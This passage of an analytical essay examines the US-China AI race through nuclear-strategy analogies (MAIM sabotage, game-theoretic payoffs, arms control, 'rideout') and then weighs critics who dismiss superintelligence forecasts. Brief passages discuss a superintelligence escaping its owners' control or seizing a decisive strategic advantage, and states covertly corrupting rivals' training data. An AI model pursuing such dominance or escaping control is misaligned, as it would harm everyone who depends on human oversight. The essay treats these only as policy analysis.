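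The Soviet Communist Party wanted a national computer network to collect economic data and optimise production, and the CIA set up a panel to investigate. The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* quotes a 1962 memo in which Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, feared that by 1970 "self-teaching computers" might manage whole Soviet industries. Soviet bureaucrats moved too slowly for that to happen. Schlesinger had treated a plan almost as if it were a capability, and someone who judges a foreign AI programme by its announced targets could easily make the same mistake.

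AI writers mention the Manhattan Project more often than any other race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar project for advanced AI. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, warned in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that such a project might spur China to race too. He also thought a moratorium might let China get ahead. The Manhattan Project is an odd model for a race, because Germany had largely given up on building a bomb by 1942, while the Americans were still hurrying to beat it.

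A panel convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cautioned against picturing the contest with China as a simple or symmetric race. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth points out another weakness in the nuclear comparison. He notes that Cold War game theory had human players and a technology with no aims of its own, and asks what happens when AI models themselves become players. Unlike the winner of the nuclear race, which could keep control of its bombs, a country that won the race to superintelligence might not control what it had built.

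American officials still use the language of a race. The White House called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race" and compared the contest to the space race. Donald Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI wins." In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents. "Superintelligence" had thus become an official American term for something to negotiate about as well as win, but the Chinese statement, according to Reuters, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

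### First-mover advantage

The United States had the only atomic bombs from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it offered to give them up once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the other members to outvote it.

Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly before it ended. Von Neumann favoured a preventive war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons.

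In his 2014 book, Bostrom uses this history to discuss what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas large enough to achieve complete world domination. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years but did not use it to dominate the world. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent machine in a similar position would be less likely to hold back, because human organisations hesitate over risks, disagree internally and are often confused about what they want.

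The size of the advantage depends on how fast the leader is improving. If a rival is *m* months behind and capability doubles every *d* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*m*/*d*).

Good's intelligence explosion matters to strategists because the same lead gives a larger advantage when AI improves faster. If capability doubles every year, a side with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, that side is 64 times as capable. These figures assume that the rival stays six months behind, but a rival that steals the leader's model can close the gap at once. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research, and that the leader could use it to interfere with its rival's work and develop "wonder weapons".

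Even a country with a large lead in AI would need a way to defeat its rivals' nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI, distinguishes two kinds of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon but would still have to fear its missiles. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that threat, because the country could find every submarine and mobile launcher or shoot down whatever they fired.

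The second kind needs ideas, but also sensors and interceptors that have to be manufactured and tested. A rival who sees this happening can build more missiles or act early. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues more broadly that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A RAND report funded partly by philanthropic donors also treats the economic question as open, asking when an early lead in AGI produces lasting dominance instead of temporary gains. In the case of the atomic bomb, the American monopoly lasted four years, and the United States gained much less from it than Russell or von Neumann thought possible.

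### Deterrence by sabotage

Each superpower could eventually destroy the other even after a surprise attack, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their missile defences and so kept both exposed to retaliation.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an AI counterpart to mutual assured destruction, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, because its owners might either use a superintelligence against them or lose control of it. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter countries from trying. The rivals could start by spying, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, then openly attack power and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centre.

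Hendrycks and colleagues think a country couldn't protect its superintelligence project from sabotage. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction. They recommend putting large data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves ordinary customers.

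MAIM threatens a country that has attacked nobody, which makes it closer to the preventive war that von Neumann wanted than to nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an attack. The country under attack could also hit back. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed the proposal for RAND, and Mazarr summed up its objections in RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says the threat isn't credible, because neither country has the means to carry it out without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either would have good enough intelligence about the other's projects, or that they could agree on what counts as a bid for dominance.

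The lack of a threshold is especially serious. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, but a country watching a rival's training run has to guess where it will lead. Suppose a successful project would cost the rival's neighbour 100, sabotage stops it half the time, and retaliation for the sabotage costs 10. If the neighbour thinks the project has a probability *p* of succeeding, sabotage is worthwhile when

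0.5 × 100 × *p* > 10,

or when *p* is above 20%. An analyst who puts the chance at 10% will recommend waiting, and one who puts it at 30% will recommend an attack. If the rival keeps good backups and sabotage works only one time in five, the threshold rises to 50%. The rival can't see these estimates, so it doesn't know which project will provoke an attack.

Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but they also recommend attacks that look like ordinary faults. Training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which helps to hide the saboteur. But a country that blames a failed run on its own software does not learn that it crossed a rival's red line. Similarly, the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* fails to deter an attack because the Soviets have kept it secret.

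These objections weaken the claim that MAIM would be stable more than the prediction that countries will be tempted to sabotage each other, because that temptation could lead to war.

### Root's prisoner's dilemma

RAND has applied its best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, to this temptation. The borrowing from nuclear strategy is explicit in RAND's newsletter *The Race to AGI* (2025), which introduces the dilemma as an idea from RAND in the 1950s and then presents a study of how it might apply to the United States and China.

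Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) takes the comparison further. It starts with a single-round game in which two countries each choose between cooperation and sabotage. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. He also finds that shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

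Some invented numbers show how shared risk can do this. In the middle column of the table, sabotage is always the better choice. The United States gets 5 from sabotage and 4 from cooperation if China cooperates, and 2 from sabotage and 0 from cooperation if China sabotages. For the last column, suppose that each country that sabotages adds a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would lower both countries' payoffs by 30, which reduces both payoffs by 1.5 on average.

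| Policies | Payoffs to US, China | Payoffs with shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Only the US sabotages | 5, 0 | 3.5, −1.5 |
| Only China sabotages | 0, 5 | −1.5, 3.5 |
| Both sabotage | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |

With the risk included, a country that expects cooperation should cooperate, because 4 is more than 3.5, but one that expects sabotage should still sabotage, because −1 is better than −1.5. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. It has two equilibria, and which one the countries reach depends on whether they trust each other. If the loss from the catastrophe were 60 instead of 30, cooperation would be the better choice whatever the other country did.

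*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also arrives at a stag hunt, after raising its value for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 and arguing that cooperation can reduce the chance of war. Nobody has measured either value. As in Dalkey's model of nuclear targeting, changing one assumption produces a different game.

Countries that share a danger won't necessarily hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which countries race even though they expect to lose by racing, because coming second looks worse. In the bottom row of the table, for example, both countries would be better off at zero, but either would do even worse by stopping alone.

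The risk also has to depend on what the countries do. If a careless company or a terrorist group creates the same danger under every policy, it lowers every payoff by the same amount, so the choice stays the same. And both governments have to believe in the danger. If China accepts the 5% figure but the United States thinks the risk is zero, the United States will sabotage regardless of what China does, and China, knowing this, will sabotage too.

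### Arms control

After the Baruch Plan failed, the superpowers made more progress with narrower agreements. They limited things they could count, and each could check the other's missile silos by satellite. There has been one narrow agreement on AI so far. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) recalls that in November 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't limit how capable an AI may become. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of a wider agreement, and the talks announced that September have yet to produce one.

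Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* starts with domestic oversight. If officials can't tell what their own AI industry is doing, they can't prove to a rival that it is keeping an agreement. The report therefore treats licences, audits and registers of computing power as security measures. In its two-stage model, each country first chooses how closely to oversee its companies, then decides in each round whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

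Repeated rounds can support cooperation, as Nash told Flood and Dresher, but the threat of punishment deters less if the game is about to end. Suppose the payoffs are those in the middle column of the table and either country will answer one act of sabotage with sabotage forever. If *δ* is the chance of another round before AGI arrives, a country that always cooperates expects a total of 4/(1 − *δ*), while one that cheats expects 5 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good if *δ* ≥ 1/3, so the agreement can survive as long as the chance of AGI arriving before the next round is no more than two in three.

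If the prospect of a wonder weapon raises the immediate gain of cheating from 5 to 7, the same calculation requires *δ* ≥ 3/5, so the agreement fails once the chance of AGI before the next round passes 40%. This may be why Root finds that repetition doesn't sustain cooperation. The calculation also assumes that the victim notices the cheating immediately. If detection takes three rounds, the cheater collects the higher payoff three times before the punishment starts.

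In the RAND model, too, verification matters less as AGI appears to get closer. The proposed remedy is for countries to design in advance rewards and penalties that would apply after AGI arrives. For example, they could agree to share the economic benefits only with countries that had complied. But a country that expected to win a strategic monopoly would not need a share. Cold War negotiators rarely had to plan for a date after which one side might be able to ignore the treaty.

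### Riding out the race

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) question the assumption that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They think this expectation is dangerous because it gives both sides a reason to act desperately. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against new AI weapons, so that a rival's breakthrough would not be an emergency. Their strategy involves neither slowing AI down nor trying to win the race.

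Speakers on a RAND podcast (2026) compared the transition to shooting the rapids, where much of the task is keeping the boat upright. The name "rideout" comes from nuclear forces that could survive an attack without having to respond immediately. The American bombers in Wohlstetter's study might not have survived one, but by the late 1960s both superpowers had weapons that would, so their leaders could wait in a crisis.

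This advice conflicts with MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller want AI infrastructure to withstand an attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues want it to stay vulnerable so that the threat of sabotage works. During the Cold War, a superpower could do both by protecting its missiles and leaving its cities exposed. A data centre is both the asset a rival can threaten and the source of the power the rival fears, so protecting it also removes the restraint on its owner. But a country that can ride out a rival's breakthrough has less need to sabotage it. I think that makes Rideout the safer plan, if the defences can be built in time. It would fail if a breakthrough brought a strategic monopoly within weeks.

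RAND's "Freedom of Action" paper of September 2026 says that nobody yet knows enough to choose one strategy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and so not a neutral reader, summarises it in his newsletter. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, it sets out seven possible strategies, from American dominance and a verified global halt to hardened settlements where some people might survive if everything else failed. The choice depends on five uncertainties:

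- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
- whether countries can cooperate on restraint
- whether one country can gain a decisive strategic advantage
- whether anyone can suppress a rival's AI programme

Acting alone may make sense if one country can win outright and stay ahead, but if nobody can win, a strategy of dominance gives up the benefits of cooperation without gaining anything in return. The paper recommends spending money now on safety research, ways to verify agreements and emergency plans, so that the government can still choose between the two approaches when it knows more.

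Keeping both options open is reasonable if the government learns whether cooperation is feasible before either option closes. Suppose there is an even chance that cooperation is feasible, and that it is worth 10 if feasible and nothing if not, while racing is worth 4 either way. Choosing cooperation now has an expected value of 5. If keeping both options open reduces the final value by 1, waiting for the answer raises the expected value to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 6. But if the government has to choose before it learns the answer, the best it can expect is 5 − 1 = 4. In the RAND model of mutual restraint, cooperation gets harder as AGI approaches, so it may well be the first option to close.

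## Does the origin of the idea count against it?

Plans for sabotage, for treaties and for getting through a race all assume that someone might build a superintelligence. Several critics think governments should be much slower to assume this, partly because of where the idea came from and who repeats it now.

### Three critics

O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". In his account, the heads of AI companies warn of a catastrophe that only they can prevent, which justifies enormous investment and leaves the decisions to them. Meanwhile, politicians neglect the harm AI already does, for example to warehouse workers whose every movement is timed by software. He thinks the companies also benefit from the usual forecast, which always puts AGI five to 20 years away, near enough to attract money but too far off for anyone to be held accountable for the prediction.

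Grba's conference paper *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025, reposted February 2026) traces speculation about AI to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of rich donors. He argues that nobody can measure "levels" of artificial intelligence without an agreed definition of intelligence, and that forecasters have no earlier cases to learn from.

Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He calls much of the talk about it bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that the speaker wants to persuade and doesn't care what is true. AI companies gain from the hype and from safety rules that make it harder for new rivals to compete, while defence contractors gain from the fear of a Chinese or Russian victory. Lindsay worries more about a financial crash when the hype fails.

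If someone built AGI next year, Lindsay would be wrong. Grba could still say that nobody had been in a position to predict it. O'Sullivan's argument would hardly change, because he says it doesn't depend on whether AGI arrives, and the machine's owners would have more power than ever. The critics also disagree about the history. O'Sullivan traces the idea of runaway improvement to von Neumann, whereas Grba, relying on two later books, writes that von Neumann considered it in the mid-1940s and rejected it.

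Lindsay also makes a much weaker argument from logic. He says he finds contradictions in Henry Kissinger's last book, which predicts that AI will both determine the world's order and destabilise it, and he points out that anything follows from a contradiction. But these predictions don't contradict each other, since nuclear weapons both shaped the Cold War order and threatened to end it.

### When an origin matters

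The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Srinivasan traces the name to a 1934 book by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. She adds that when the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the discovery of a theory from its justification, he seems to have been answering the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his.

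It is a mistake to reject an idea just because of where it came from. In the stock example, the chemist August Kekulé dreamt of a snake eating its tail and concluded that the benzene molecule is a ring. The dream was no evidence, but it doesn't count against the experiments that later supported him. Some dismissals of AI risk make this mistake, or one close to it. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, quotes a Washington Post article that traced the worry to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture", but people at the fringes can be right.

 

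*Big bang, low bar* reports that the same article quoted critics who said the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". A resemblance to religion doesn't make a claim false, though it would matter if it meant that believers ignore evidence.

McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, argues that the Kekulé example used in logic classes misleads students, because origins sometimes matter. Suppose your fuel gauge reads full, and a friend discovers that the wire to the tank has snapped. The needle would point to "full" whatever was in the tank, so you have lost your reason to believe that the tank is full, though you haven't gained a reason to believe that it is empty.

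Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general argument in two premises: some process explains why a person holds a belief, and that process doesn't track the truth. If both hold, the belief is unjustified, though it may still be true. The argument also requires that the process explain the belief without leaving room for good reasons, and the person can still justify the belief by finding good reasons later.

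Good's weight of evidence is a way to quantify this. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the head of an AI company would announce that superintelligence is near if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Someone who starts at even odds should be only 53% confident that it is near after hearing the announcement (0.9/1.7). If the chances were 80% and 20% for an independent tester, the same announcement from the tester should raise that person's confidence from 50% to 80%. An announcement that is equally likely in both cases shouldn't change anyone's confidence.

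Critics and believers will disagree about which process produced a belief. Turing may have expected machines to think because he had proved something about universal machines, or because codebreaking had taught him to see thought as code. Srinivasan doubts that anyone can settle such questions without first deciding whether the belief is reasonable. The argument also applies to critics, since scholars of culture have professional reasons to conclude that intelligence depends on culture.

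### Is intelligence one scale?

This test counts against the belief that intelligence is a single scale. A game produces a winner and an IQ test produces a number whether or not a single ability explains the result. Ashby could therefore write about an IQ of a million without any evidence that one was possible.

The belief has some independent support. In 1904, long before RAND, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. But his finding was about people and need not hold for machines. The computers of 1950 could multiply faster than any person but couldn't hold a conversation. Recent AI models' scores on different tests do tend to rise together, but this could happen without a single underlying ability, because developers try to improve each new model on many tests at once.

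Superintelligence doesn't require a single scale, however. The table gives invented scores for a person and two machines.

| Task | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 50 | 90 | 80 |
| Writing software | 50 | 80 | 70 |
| Settling a dispute at work | 50 | 20 | 60 |

Whether machine A is more intelligent than the person depends on how much each task counts. Machine A averages 63 with equal weights, but it scores 33 if settling disputes counts for 80% and the other tasks for 10% each. Machine B beats the person on every task, so it scores higher whatever the weights. Machine B fits Good's definition of a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities.

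This answers much of Grba's complaint about the missing definition of intelligence, but each row still needs its own measure. Anyone can check a proof, while the people in a dispute may disagree about whether someone has settled it well.

### Can machines pass people?

The origin of a belief matters less when people have tested the belief directly. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would become chess champion. Whatever led them to predict it, Deep Blue's victory in 1997 showed that a computer could play at that level. Lindsay accepts that machines beat people at chess, Go and many other specific tasks, but he denies that one system will beat them at everything.

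The mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 is harder to dismiss as hype than an executive's forecast, because a computer can check many of the proofs without relying on the judgment of people with a stake in the result. People still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the claim in the accompanying manuscript.

These results make it harder to hold that machines can only repeat what people already know, but they don't show that a machine has surpassed people in general ability. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, and a collection of successes doesn't show how often the model fails. Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence also included general wisdom and social skills, which no proof checker can assess. Still, Lindsay's "approximately zero" for 2041 is justified only if there is a reason to think progress will stop short of the remaining tasks, and the record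 of earlier successes doesn't provide one.

The debunking argument is stronger against predictions of when AGI will arrive. If someone had forecast AGI "in 20 years" in 1965, 1985, 2005 and 2025, at most one of those forecasts could be right. Someone who gives the same answer every time is probably not basing it on the state of the machines. O'Sullivan is right to distrust such a forecast, but he exaggerates when he calls the predictions surprisingly stable. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates 69 years apart for two versions of nearly the same question.

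Nor can a reader correct today's forecasts simply by adding a few decades, because forecasters have erred in both directions.

### Will improvement run away?

When Good first described the intelligence explosion in 1958, no machine had designed a better machine, so he could not have observed whether the gains from each generation would shrink quickly. He therefore had no evidence about the size of the gains when he wrote "unquestionably", and later authors who quoted the word added no such evidence. O'Sullivan similarly writes that repetition gave these speculations "the weight of prophecy".

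*The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, recommends that people who lose confidence in a source also suspect the ideas that came from it, without assuming that the opposite is true. Someone who learned about AI from Good's paragraph should therefore ask which of his premises have independent support.

There is now some evidence that machines can help to improve machines. METR found that AI has sped up Anthropic's research, when it might instead have found no effect. The finding doesn't show whether the gains will last.

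### Bodies, culture and institutions

O'Sullivan thinks intelligence belongs to particular bodies, relationships and places. Grba cites scientists who regard it as an evolved biological phenomenon, which a computer may be unable to reproduce. Lindsay quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that "computers don't give a damn". Dreyfus had made a related argument against the programs of the 1960s.

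Lindsay applies this to war. Sensors can observe the enemy, weapons can act quickly and AI can fill in missing data, but people still have to supply the goals and values that guide a decision. This is a good description of who ought to decide, but it doesn't show that a machine could never make the decision. A government can hand over authority to a system that shouldn't have it, as Wiener feared.

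The objection seriously weakens the idea that a mind could conquer the world just by thinking. Suppose a new medicine takes ten years to develop, two for working out what to try and eight for trials. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need eight years. A decisive strategic advantage would likewise depend on factories, electricity and people willing to cooperate. A machine might persuade or pay people to help, but both take time and give others a chance to notice.

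This objection weakens arguments about AI research less, because much of that research takes place on computers, though researchers still need chips and experiments. A machine without a culture of its own might also still be able to use ours, since language models learn from an enormous record of what people have written. They may lack much that people never write down, such as how a particular office really works, but people can test for these gaps in knowledge and ability.

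Some warnings about AI don't assume that it has a body or general intelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for designing medicines that researchers repurposed in 2022. It generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Making such a weapon would still take people and equipment, but the system only had to be good at one task.

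Wiener's warning about badly stated goals may even be stronger if Haugeland is right that computers don't give a damn. A machine that pursues points in a war game is dangerous because it doesn't care about cities. Lindsay could answer that a machine that cares about nothing will never be competent enough to be a threat. That claim is about performance, so performance tests can provide evidence against it.

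### What the idea does

A history can also show what effects an idea has and whose power it serves. Srinivasan finds this approach in Nietzsche and Foucault, who were less interested in whether beliefs were true than in these questions. Most of O'Sullivan's argument takes this approach. A warning can be true and still help the people who give it, and a company can exploit a real danger.

His central claim, that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms, needs evidence about the effects of such talk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about catastrophe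 made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a larger experiment didn't reproduce the result.

An advocacy group's study supports the same conclusion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction is a poor way to capture the public's attention.

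But O'Sullivan worries mainly about politicians, researchers and funders, whom neither study tested. Reading headlines for a few minutes also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. Grba reports that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave about $413 million for research on AI risks between 2012 and 2024. Showing that this money displaced work on present harms would require knowing what the donors would otherwise have funded.

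O'Sullivan's evidence from government is mixed. He says President Biden's executive order on AI placed its firmest duties on the largest models, but he also notes that it covered civil rights and labour. Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, well before the essay appeared. In that case, protections against present and future harms ended together, which one would not expect if the two kinds of protection simply competed with each other.

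Swoboda and colleagues also question whether fear of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Readers may want to check the argument more carefully for that reason, but the affiliation doesn't show that it is wrong.

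The critics disagree about what the companies want from governments. O'Sullivan says that talk of superintelligence helps them avoid regulation, while Lindsay and Grba say that it helps large companies get rules that favour them. Either could be true of a particular company at a particular time. But someone who counts both support for regulation and opposition to it as proof of self-interest would reach the same conclusion whatever the companies did.

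The idea is also useful to people who want to stop the companies. Yudkowsky has called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, which would end the race O'Sullivan objects to. O'Sullivan suggests that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, and that countries could agree to limit the most dangerous research. People who fear superintelligence and people who consider it a distraction could support both measures.
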